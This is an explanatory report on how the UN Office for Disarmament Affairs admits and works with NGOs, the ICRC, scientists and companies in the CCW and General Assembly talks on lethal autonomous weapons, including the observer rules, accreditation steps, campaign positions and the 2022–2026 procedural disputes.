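# How the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs works with civil society on autonomous weapons

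## The forums, UNODA's role and how outside groups are admitted

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments discuss these weapons at the United Nations mainly in Geneva and New York. In Geneva they meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. In New York they meet under the General Assembly, whose First Committee handles disarmament. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN Secretariat, services the meetings in both cities but has no vote.

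Campaign groups, universities and companies have no vote either, but they can attend meetings and often speak. The usual term for them in UN documents is "civil society". Kumar and Pytlak (2020) explain in *NGO Participation in Multilateral and Multistakeholder Forums* that this term is more or less interchangeable with non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and sometimes includes academia and industry. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a separate category because it has a recognised role under the laws of war.

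### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

States that have joined the CCW are called High Contracting Parties. They meet every year, and normally every five years they hold a Review Conference, which reviews the treaty and can set new mandates. The Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, established the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE). All High Contracting Parties belong to the group, and UNODA describes its meetings as open to other states, international organisations, civil society and academia. In 2026 the group had ten days of meetings, on 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September.

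States mandated the GGE to formulate, "by consensus", a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to UNODA's page for the 2025 sessions. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument should be a treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it, or something non-binding. The chair revises a draft of the elements, called the "rolling text", between sessions.

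The CCW decides by consensus, so any one High Contracting Party can block a text, a mandate or even the routine business at the start of a meeting. The First Committee, which meets for five weeks from early October, votes on resolutions and forwards those it adopts to the full General Assembly. A minority there can't block a resolution, which is partly why states impatient with the CCW in Geneva took the subject to the General Assembly in New York. A resolution does not bind governments as a treaty does, but it can order a report or convene a meeting and set who may attend, which matters a good deal to outside groups.

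### What UNODA runs and what only states can decide

The GGE's secretariat is the CCW Implementation Support Unit, an office within UNODA's Geneva branch. Before each session the unit circulates an aide-mémoire on how to attend. It handles registration through Indico, the UN's online event system. UNODA posts the agenda, drafts and working papers on the meeting's web page. Its Geneva staff also take room requests for side events, which are briefings and panels that delegations and outside groups hold around the official sessions.

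Much of the rest is clerical. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) make the secretariat responsible for interpretation, translation, document circulation, summary records and sound recordings. For NGOs, UNODA's *Civil society and disarmament* also lists online accreditation, help with exhibits and side events at UN headquarters, and arrangements for NGO speakers "when they are invited" to address a meeting.

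States, not UNODA, decide whom to invite. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2025) for that November's annual CCW meeting put before states the agenda itself, the rules of procedure, the finances and issues related to the support unit. A year earlier, states had set the dates of the 2025 GGE sessions and adopted the cost estimates for them. States also confirm the official who serves as a meeting's secretary-general. In 2016 they confirmed Mary Soliman, then acting director of UNODA's Geneva branch, according to the United Nations report of the Fifth Review Conference. When they adopted the rules that year, they also suspended rule 43, which in the 2006 draft requires summary records and sound recordings.

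UNODA has more latitude in meetings it organises at the General Assembly's request. At the New York consultations of May 2025, its officials gave the welcoming and closing remarks and introduced the Secretary-General's report. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the GGE's chair, in den Bosch, thanked the office for the opportunity to brief the meeting. But states had already decided the meeting's length, its subject and who could be invited. The Secretary-General accepted the same limit in his 2018 Agenda for Disarmament, where he pledged to work *with Member States* to bring more experts, companies and civil society groups into disarmament meetings. UNODA can make access easier or harder in practice, but it cannot grant a right to speak that governments have withheld.

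### The CCW's rules for observers

Everyone at a CCW meeting who is not a High Contracting Party is an observer, with no part in decisions. The Fifth Review Conference adopted its rules of procedure as document CCW/CONF.V/4, which UNODA still listed as background for the 2023 annual meeting. The observers' chapter has changed little since the United Nations issued rules for the conference that drew up the CCW. Rules 47, 48 and 49 of that early version dealt with UN bodies, the ICRC and NGOs, and the 2006 draft has the same headings under the same numbers. The United Nations' *Règlement intérieur des conférences annuelles des Hautes Parties contractantes au Protocole II* (2013), which governs yearly conferences under the CCW's protocol on mines and booby-traps, has almost the same provisions. The 2006 wording is therefore a fair guide to what each kind of observer may do.

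| Observer | Meetings open to it | Part in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with UN observer status, such as the EU | The conference and its subsidiary bodies | Takes part in deliberations |
| UN bodies, related agencies and other intergovernmental organisations that the conference invites | The conference and its subsidiary bodies | Takes part in deliberations |
| The ICRC | The conference and its subsidiary bodies | Takes part in deliberations, in particular to offer its expertise |
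| NGOs | Public meetings of the conference and its main committees | Submits papers; speaks in plenary if the presiding officer invites it and the meeting approves |

The column on meetings matters because a group that came to influence the wording of a text may be excluded when delegates settle it. Under the 2006 draft, plenary and main committee meetings are public unless the body decides otherwise, "for instance for the negotiation of proposals". Working groups generally meet in private. The ICRC can attend when they draft text, but NGOs cannot.

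NGOs also face a test of subject matter. They may write and speak on questions in which they have "a special competence", and they attend and contribute at their own cost. On request they receive the conference's documents. The secretariat circulates written statements in whatever languages and quantities the author supplies, so an NGO that wants its paper in French or Arabic has to pay for the translation. (The 2006 draft has what looks like a numbering slip here. Its rule on written statements refers back to a rule on private meetings and misses both the ICRC and NGOs. The 2013 text includes both.)

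All participants, including states, need the president's permission to speak. States have a right of reply, while other participants can reply only if they are given the opportunity.

Practice in the GGE has been looser than this. Kumar and Pytlak reported in 2020 that civil society could speak easily and "usually within any session", which let groups respond to the discussion as it happened. On 4 March 2026, for example, Jennifer Menninger of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of NGOs that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, addressed individual paragraphs of the rolling text (Stop Killer Robots, *Box V*, 2026). But this custom lasts only while nobody objects. Under the GGE's 2026 agenda, states had to confirm the rules before discussing substance (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*). At the same point in the 2023 annual meeting, Russia objected to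 observers' participation and argued that they should speak only in informal mode (Varella and Acheson, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, 2023). Meetings in informal mode have no formal status and usually no webcast or record.

### Getting into a GGE session

The process starts with the aide-mémoire. According to UNODA's page for the meeting, the support unit sent it out twice in 2026: on 26 January, five weeks before the session that opened on 2 March, and on 29 June, nine weeks before the one that opened on 31 August.

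An NGO or academic institution then writes to the unit on its official letterhead to ask to participate, giving the full names and titles of the people it will send and enclosing a mission statement or a summary of its work. If it has never attended a CCW meeting, it also describes its earlier dealings with the UN on disarmament. Kumar and Pytlak quote these requirements from the notice for the 2019 GGE, and UNODA (2023) set out the same ones, nearly word for word, for other CCW meetings. Under UNODA's *Aide Mémoire 16th Annual Conference of Protocol V*, international organisations write only to inform the unit that they are coming, while NGOs have to request to participate.

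Each person then registers on Indico. In 2023, even people who already held a UN grounds pass had to do this. For the March 2026 session, the system also checked the quality of the applicant's photograph, which the United Nations' *2026 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* page says the UN's security department recommended.

NGOs can gain admission to the GGE easily by the standards of disarmament diplomacy. Many UN meetings favour NGOs with consultative status at the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN's formal accreditation for such groups, but Kumar and Pytlak found no such distinction at the GGE. They also describe conferences on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where member states approve each NGO on a no-objection basis, so a single government can keep a group out. The GGE procedure they describe has no such step.

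Registered groups can also submit working papers and organise side events. Of the five numbered working papers on UNODA's page for the 2026 GGE, one came from the ICRC and one from the Human Flag Association, an NGO. In 2025, all nine came from states or the chair. Outside groups also organised five of the side events in 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held one on military procurement with Canada's defence department, PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung held one on human control, and Stop Killer Robots held three, including a conversation with investors. Nearly all of them took place over lunch, when delegates are free to attend.

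Observers have some contact with the chair before anyone travels. On 28 January 2026 he held an online consultation for them and explained his latest changes to the rolling text, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). This may be the most useful meeting of the year for a group with no travel budget.

### Written views and the New York consultations

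The General Assembly first let outside groups contribute on autonomous weapons through written submissions. Under resolution 78/241, of December 2023, the Secretary-General sought the views of states and invited submissions from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) was among the NGOs that sent one; its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, links to the text in *2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A written submission was the easiest way to take part, since it required no travel and no pass. However, the consolidated summary in the resulting UN report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), draws on the submissions of Member States and observer States. A diplomat who read only the summary would not have seen the NGOs' arguments.

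In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, which convened two days of informal consultations to discuss the report. States opened them to the "full participation" of international and regional organisations, the ICRC and civil society, "including the scientific community and industry". NGOs need an invitation and the meeting's approval to speak at the CCW in Geneva, whereas states had agreed months beforehand to let them participate in the New York consultations. Outside groups still had no role in decisions, because the consultations were held only to air views.

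UNODA ran the admission. UNODA's *NGO Accreditation and Registration* (2025) shows that the online form opened on 25 February and closed on 30 April, for a meeting on 12 and 13 May. Reaching Critical Will published the steps for civil society:

1. The organisation submits a letter on its official letterhead, through the form, naming everyone it wants to accredit.
2. If it has no ECOSOC status, it adds information on its purpose and its programmes, and an overview of any past dealings with the UN. Scientists and companies supply the same on the letterhead of their institute or firm.
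3. UNODA emails the outcome. A group with provisional approval asks its representatives to register individually through the same form, with the letter attached. The system rejects an application without it.
4. Anyone who needs a temporary pass collects it from UNODA staff, with photo identification and a printed approval letter.

Accreditation and individual registration had the same deadline, 6 p.m. on 30 April, but registration came after provisional approval. A group that sent its first letter that afternoon was probably too late.

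The statements on UNODA's page for the meeting suggest that the promise was kept. Texts from NGOs or research institutes appear under every topic: law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology, ethics and regional initiatives. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots gave a briefing in the segment introducing the Secretary-General's report, and SIPRI's Laura Bruun gave one on the law. The page also has statements from Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Article 36 and Privacy International. It has none from companies, although the resolution had explicitly welcomed industry.

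States have since used the formula again. UNODA (2026) quoted it, with academia and the "technical community" added, in a letter to civil society. The letter was about three days of exchanges on military AI in Geneva that June, under resolution 80/58.

### The First Committee's ninety minutes

The First Committee's regular autumn session gives NGOs much less opportunity to speak. Anyone with a valid UN grounds pass can attend, but as of 2020, according to Kumar and Pytlak, NGOs had a single 90-minute slot to cover all of disarmament, from nuclear weapons to small arms. The slot used to come at the end of the thematic debate, just before voting. NGOs complained that this weakened the effect of their statements, and in 2016 states decided to move it earlier, between the general debate and the thematic one.

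Two coordinating organisations allocate the speaking time. The custom has been one statement per topic, usually from the main campaign on that issue, so a small group is more likely to add its name or a sentence to a joint statement than to make its own. UNODA currently works with Ray Acheson of WILPF for meetings on weapons of mass destruction or emerging technologies, and with Elli Kytomaki of the International Action Network on Small Arms for meetings on conventional weapons. Autonomous weapons could fall under either category, but the GGE's full title includes "emerging technologies", which suggests that Acheson is the relevant contact.

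WILPF has an unusual combination of roles at these meetings. It helps arrange NGO statements, makes its own, and publishes much of the public account of the meetings through Reaching Critical Will, including Acheson's reports. These accounts are detailed, but they come from a participant that campaigns on the issue.

### One small NGO, two meetings

Suppose a four-person NGO in Nairobi, with no ECOSOC status and no history at the UN, wants to speak at the May 2025 consultations and at the GGE in March 2026.

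In early March 2025 the group fills in UNODA's form and uploads a letter naming one representative, along with a page on its purpose and programmes. It has no past dealings with the UN to report, which the instructions allow ("if any"). Provisional approval arrives by email, and the representative registers well before 30 April. She prepares a statement on one of the programme's topics, such as humanitarian concerns, collects her pass in New York and asks to speak. The consultations are open to full participation by civil society, so she does not have to argue for her right to speak.

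She has to apply again for Geneva, because New York accreditation does not carry over. The annual CCW meeting in November 2025 sets the GGE's dates, so a group that follows the meeting can start saving and planning then. The aide-mémoire follows on 26 January. If the unit asks for the same things as in the past, she sends a request on letterhead and a mission statement, and she can now list the May consultations as previous contact with the UN. She then registers on Indico and flies to Geneva.

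A representative of an outside group can ask the chair for the floor when the GGE reaches the part of the rolling text that concerns her. Past practice suggests she will probably get it, though she formally needs the chair's invitation and the meeting's approval. She has no right to attend if the GGE goes into a private meeting. She could also submit a working paper or ask UNODA for a room at lunchtime.

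Taking part requires two intercontinental trips for perhaps two short statements. This helps explain why most of the NGOs that Kumar and Pytlak saw at the GGE belonged to the Stop Killer Robots coalition. A member that can't afford to travel can at least ask a coalition colleague already in Geneva to make its point.

### Academics, companies and the groups that stay at home

Universities are admitted to CCW meetings through the same process as NGOs, and the registration notices list the two together. University participants need not be advocates. ACGO's *Geneva* (2026) describes how a University of Halle team did fieldwork at the March 2026 session, giving delegations a closed questionnaire to record national positions and observing the negotiations on the rolling text. Scientists have also attended as members of Stop Killer Robots or as speakers on expert panels that GGE chairs arranged.

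The route for companies is less clear. The New York procedure let them apply on their own letterhead, as NGOs did. The CCW notices of 2019 and 2023 refer to "NGOs and academic institutions" and do not name firms. However, a state may include the advisers it requires in its delegation, and that looks like the more natural route for an arms manufacturer's engineer. Such an adviser sits with the national delegation and is not identified as industry.

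There is little evidence on who fails to get in. NGOs pay their own way under the CCW rules, and five weeks is not long to arrange travel and get a Swiss visa. Judging from the rules and the calendar, the burden presumably falls hardest on small groups far from Geneva. People who stay at home can watch the formal meetings of the 2026 GGE on UN Web TV, but they can't ask to speak.

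## What campaigners, the ICRC and scientists bring to the talks

According to SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), civil society groups and the UN's special rapporteurs (independent human rights experts) were the first to raise public concern about autonomous weapons. Governments began formal discussions in Geneva later. Since then, outside groups have supplied legal arguments, draft wording, publicity and a running count of the states that want a treaty. Some of their wording entered the GGE's text, but states cut part of it in the group's final week.

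### Human Rights Watch

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, an NGO based in New York, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war, partly because telling a civilian from a fighter often depends on reading a person's intentions, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. It called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of these weapons before any army had them. Two days later the US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but banned nothing outright. The debate among states has roughly followed these two positions ever since.

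Later reports dealt more with what a treaty should contain. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, set out common ground for a treaty ahead of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference that December. Just before the conference, the clinic's *Crunch time on killer robots* reported that most High Contracting Parties at the latest GGE session had called for a new legally binding instrument. A minority had replied that existing law was enough.

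In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), delivered on 28 January, Human Rights Watch asked the chair to delete a phrase from the draft text that introduced one set of safeguards as "in addition to their legal obligations". It pointed out that many states already have a legal duty to review new weapons, and said the phrase would give those safeguards less weight than the rest if the text became a treaty.

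### Stop Killer Robots

NGOs formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. In 2018 it had 76 member organisations in 32 countries, and its coordinator was Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. It has since grown to more than 250 members in some 70 countries. A steering committee of member NGOs guides it, and it now has its own staff under an executive director, Nicole van Rooijen.

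The coalition began by asking for a pre-emptive ban. Stop Killer Robots (2020) combined a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons with a duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It now supports a "two-tier" treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its demands for the end of the GGE's mandate appear in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published that August:

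- States should use the GGE's text as the starting point for negotiating a legally binding instrument, and should not weaken it first.
- The negotiating mandate should last one year.
- The negotiations should address a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that target people.
- If consensus fails at the Review Conference, states can use Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of High Contracting Parties can have a negotiating conference convened.

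The Stop Killer Robots coalition cares more about starting treaty negotiations than about which forum hosts them. It has widened its work to include AI systems that help people choose targets, which fall outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, but it says the treaty is still its main goal.

WILPF belongs to the coalition, and its Reaching Critical Will programme publishes reports that record arguments UN documents usually leave out. Its *CCW Report* on the November 2025 annual meeting, for example, describes how the Eastern European Group gave up its right to nominate the next Review Conference's president. The task passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, and the report suggests that few wanted the job. A Swiss diplomat, Julien Thöni, eventually presided. The programme also archives delegations' statements on its website, and the ICRC's legal paper on autonomous weapons cites a joint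 statement by 70 states from there.

### What the ICRC wants prohibited and restricted

The ICRC does not object to autonomy in itself. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers any weapon that strikes when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the heat signature of a type of vehicle. The definition does not depend on AI, and it includes mines and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from June 2026, the ICRC says it does not aim to ban all the weapons its definition covers.

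The ICRC's legal concern is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war require a commander to distinguish civilians from military targets, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make those judgements in advance for every strike it might carry out while active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only when tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

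On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended two prohibitions, which it still supports. The first covers unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Weapons that keep learning after activation are an obvious candidate. The second covers autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force to people. A person's legal status can change in seconds, such as when a soldier surrenders or is wounded, and a sensor may not detect the change. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to replacing a human decision to kill with a machine process.

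For everything else it wants restrictions. The current list is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026):

- Targets limited to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and radars.
- Limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it can strike.
- Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off as far as feasible. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

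The limit on targets matters because an object's status can change. A tank is always a military objective, but a civilian bus is one only while it is carrying troops. An autonomous weapon activated during that time might hit the bus after it has gone back to carrying passengers.

In 2021 the ICRC offered the limits on targets and situations as examples of what states might do ("such as"), but in the newer paper it says that new rules must include them. It has also turned its position into treaty language, proposing in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) to outlaw autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

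The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots now agree on most of the substance. Both want a binding two-tier treaty with a ban on anti-personnel systems, and both accept the GGE's text as a basis for negotiating it. Their timetables also match, since the ICRC asked for negotiations in 2027 and the campaign for a one-year mandate. They differ more in method. The campaign builds its case around meaningful human control as a general principle. The ICRC relies on specific limits that an officer or engineer could apply, and it told the Secretary-General in 2024 that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty does not name it as a requirement. In 2026 the ICRC also called for a new CCW protocol, while the campaign was openly prepared to pursue a treaty outside the CCW.

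### The scientists' letters of 2015 and 2017

AI researchers made their best-known intervention on 28 July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and leading academics such as Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers. The letter, which had no specific addressee, called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" to prevent an arms race in military AI. It gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria, and it excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make the targeting decisions.

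The second letter, dated 21 August 2017, was addressed to the CCW by name. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised it, and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed it, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. The GGE's first session was due to open that day but was cancelled because High Contracting Parties pay for CCW meetings themselves and some had failed to pay. The founders regretted the cancellation, offered their engineers' technical advice and urged governments to redouble their efforts at the session then planned for November.

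The request in the 2017 letter does not contain the word "ban", though newspapers widely reported the letter as a call for one. The founders asked the High Contracting Parties to work at preventing an arms race and protecting civilians, and "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". This left open whether to use a treaty, a political declaration or almost any other measure. The GGE met from 13 to 17 November 2017. Those dates were already set, so the letter is very unlikely to have saved the meeting, but it did bring a little-known treaty body a great deal of press attention.

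Neither letter has had a direct successor of the same prominence. The closest is probably the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, in which more than 200 well-known signatories asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. It concerns AI in general and was not addressed specifically to the CCW.

### Companies and investors

The founders' offer of technical advice has not led to much visible participation by companies, as the New York consultations showed. Weapons makers may prefer to talk to their own defence ministries, and those conversations do not appear in UN records.

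The campaign has tried to reach companies through their investors, and it held a side event with investors during the GGE's final session in September 2026. In its June paper, the ICRC argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risk, an argument likely to interest investors. They can put it to a company's board without waiting for states to agree, but any effect on governments' positions would be indirect and is hard to see so far.

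Philanthropic funders also take part openly. Lex International, a Geneva-based funder, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations in September 2026, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leaders of the effort to start them, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

### How the campaign counts states

Journalists and diplomats often cite the number of states that support a treaty. That number usually comes from Automated Decision Research, which Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* page identifies as the coalition's monitoring team. The team reviews statements that states make alone or in groups and records what they support. The campaign published four different figures in 2026, which are easy to confuse.

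| States | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | September 2026 | General support for a legally binding instrument, expressed at any time since monitoring began |
| 76 | September 2026 | Support for moving to negotiations on the basis of the GGE's text |
| 163 | October 2026 | Support for that autumn's General Assembly resolution |
| 98 | November 2026 | Support for, or openness to, a legally binding protocol, midway through the Review Conference |

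The count of 76 states is the best documented. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces it to a joint statement that Brazil read out for 42 countries in September 2025. A later working paper brought the total to 46 by the end of that year. The March 2026 session added 26 countries, many of them probably through a statement by the African Group, and the final session added four. Seventy of the 76 are High Contracting Parties, a majority of the CCW's 128. Some of the 76 have never explicitly asked for a legally binding instrument, so not all of them are among the 130.

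The November figure of 98 is higher partly because the test was looser. A state could qualify by being open to a protocol, whether or not it accepted the GGE's text as the basis. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* leaves out the "open to". Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), which carried an AFP report, said that around 100 countries backed binding rules within a short timeframe. That is consistent with the campaign's number, but AFP did not explain its figure, which may well have come from campaigners. The 163 in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* refers to support for a resolution, which a government can vote for without wanting a treaty.

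*The Political Landscape* (2025) gave the monitors' tally in April 2025 as 129 states in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided. Over the following year and a half, the campaign gained one state on the general question, bringing the total to 130, while the number of states that supported negotiating from the draft rose from zero to 76. The recent progress was mostly in getting sympathetic governments to commit to a particular text.

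Comparisons with the early years can also mislead because the question has changed. In 2018 the campaign reported 26 states in favour of a *ban*. Later totals count support for an instrument that might ban rather little, which explains some of the growth. The campaign has been fairly candid about such limits. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024) warned that its short summaries could not capture the full nuance of each state's position.

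### What reached the GGE's text

"Meaningful human control" is the easiest campaign idea to trace. Article 36, a British NGO in the coalition, began circulating the phrase in 2013. Article 36 (2016) listed its elements as predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with the possibility of intervening; and accountability. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control, according to Human Rights Watch's survey of countries' positions. The GGE's draft report of July 2026 required "human judgement and control" and called for the weapons' workings to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

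The resemblance to Article 36's list is striking, but it doesn't prove that Article 36 caused it. Armies want reliable weapons regardless of what NGOs write, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive used the word "judgement". Ideas have also passed from states to the ICRC. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon is very close to the one in that directive, and its 2024 submission cites working papers by Austria and other states.

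The ICRC contributed a good deal to the two-tier structure. When it published its position in May 2021, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably be guided by it. In July 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing systems that operate completely outside human control and regulating others. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a compilation by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, includes their paper. The timing fits Scharre's forecast, although France and Germany had been looking for a middle course since 2017 and might have reached this one anyway.

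States adopted the tiered structure but left out the new prohibitions that the ICRC wanted in the first tier. The July 2026 draft prohibited weapons whose effects a user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, but those laws already forbid indiscriminate weapons. In August the ICRC proposed additions so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law. One of the ICRC's proposed restrictions, which limited targets to those that are military by nature, was in the rolling text in May and December 2025 but was gone by July 2026.

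States cut more from the text at the final session. Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted report still characterises autonomous weapons, affirms the need for human judgement and control, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability, which the ICRC had asked states a few days earlier to keep. States also removed the references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on the changes. Human Rights Watch does not list a ban on anti-personnel systems among the gains, and states are unlikely to have added one at a session where they were removing weaker provisions.

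Campaigners, the ICRC and scientists seem to have had the most influence over the agenda, the vocabulary and the general shape of a treaty, and much less over rules that would stop a military power from building weapons it wants.

### Doubts about the campaign's case

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, argued that Human Rights Watch had blurred the difference in *Losing Humanity* between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and weapons that could be used unlawfully. He said most autonomous weapons would fall into the second group, and the existing rules on targeting would govern them. Opponents of a treaty still make a similar argument.

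The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and already rules out some autonomous weapons. But it argues that states disagree about what the law requires of other autonomous weapons, and that national legal reviews of new weapons cannot settle that disagreement between states. This seems a good argument for writing clearer rules. It gives less support to a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, because the case for that ban depends more on ethics and on a prediction about how such weapons would perform in combat.

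Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who favour regulation, argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign had copied its strategy from earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers and was unlikely to succeed that way. A landmine is a recognisable object, whereas autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have. In an earlier article, they had advised campaigners to put human dignity first, because the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers might weaken as the technology improves.

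The campaign has since moved in this direction, though not necessarily because of them. It now asks for regulation as well as prohibition, speaks of "digital dehumanisation" and no longer insists on a particular forum. The ICRC still draws on the precedents, arguing that bans work best when they come before a weapon spreads, as the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers did. It acknowledges that autonomous weapons as a whole have already spread, but says that armies have mostly used them against objects such as missiles and radars, so a ban on those that target people, other than mines, might still come early enough.

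The campaign's supporters also cannot outvote opponents in the GGE. Automated Decision Research found that Russia spoke more often than any other country at the March 2026 session. Of the 26 most active countries there, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. The November mandate left open whether the eventual instrument will be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quoted the coalition calling the mandate "watered-down".

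## Disputes over what observers may hear and say, 2022–2026

An outside group can influence a text only if it hears what governments object to and can respond before they settle the wording. Between 2022 and 2026, Russia repeatedly withheld its agreement at the opening of CCW meetings, usually over what observers could say there. Several meetings went ahead with the cameras off. In 2023, states also kept observers out of the room while deciding what the GGE would do next.

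### How a meeting becomes informal

States at a CCW meeting have to make a series of routine decisions before anyone can discuss weapons. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on that year's annual meeting contains the provisional agenda for the Seventh Review Conference, which has ten items before the general exchange of views, among them the agenda itself, the rules of procedure and the organisation of work. At each meeting, states confirm the existing rules. This normally takes a few seconds, as the chair asks for objections, hears none and moves on.

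If one High Contracting Party objects, the meeting cannot continue formally because the CCW does not take votes, even on procedure. Magnus Løvold points this out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), published in *Spoiler Alert*, a newsletter from the pro-treaty funder Lex International. The chair can then propose continuing in informal mode, in which delegates keep their seats and make much the same speeches without being filmed.

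Observers could lose more, depending on which rules states are willing to keep. The rules that states have failed to confirm include those that entitle the ICRC and NGOs to attend, so in practice observers stay because nobody insists that they leave. A dispute over how to interpret the observer rules can therefore leave observers with no confirmed rules to rely on.

### Cameras off, then doors closed

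The dispute in March 2022 was about Russia's own access. The GGE opened on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Russian delegation complained of discriminatory barriers to its full participation, then blocked basic procedural decisions. After two days the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, moved the meeting to an informal format so that delegates could talk, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022). Recording and live streaming ended. The campaign asked, with Damico's support, for the stream to continue, but Russia refused. For the last three days, journalists, officials in capitals and NGOs without travel money could not watch states debate several written proposals on autonomous weapons.

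At the annual meeting in November 2023, Russia demanded that observers speak only in informal mode, and the dispute took up the whole first day. The chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, made several proposals, but Russia accepted none, so states held the entire meeting informally. This had never happened before, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. Observers could still speak about mines or autonomous weapons, but on the last day states excluded them from the discussion of the draft report. States also negotiated the GGE's new mandate entirely in private. Varella and Acheson's otherwise detailed account of the meeting therefore gives the mandate's wording but not who argued for what. This is a serious gap in the record because the mandate governed the GGE's work for the next three years.

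Observers fared better in November 2024, though the meeting began in the same way. Russia tied its agreement on the rules to limits on observers and spoke on the subject six times before the meeting went informal, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024). Several hours of closed consultations failed to resolve the dispute. The livestream stopped before any substantive discussion, but NGOs could attend and speak on the second and third days, as Stop Killer Robots acknowledged with some relief in *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

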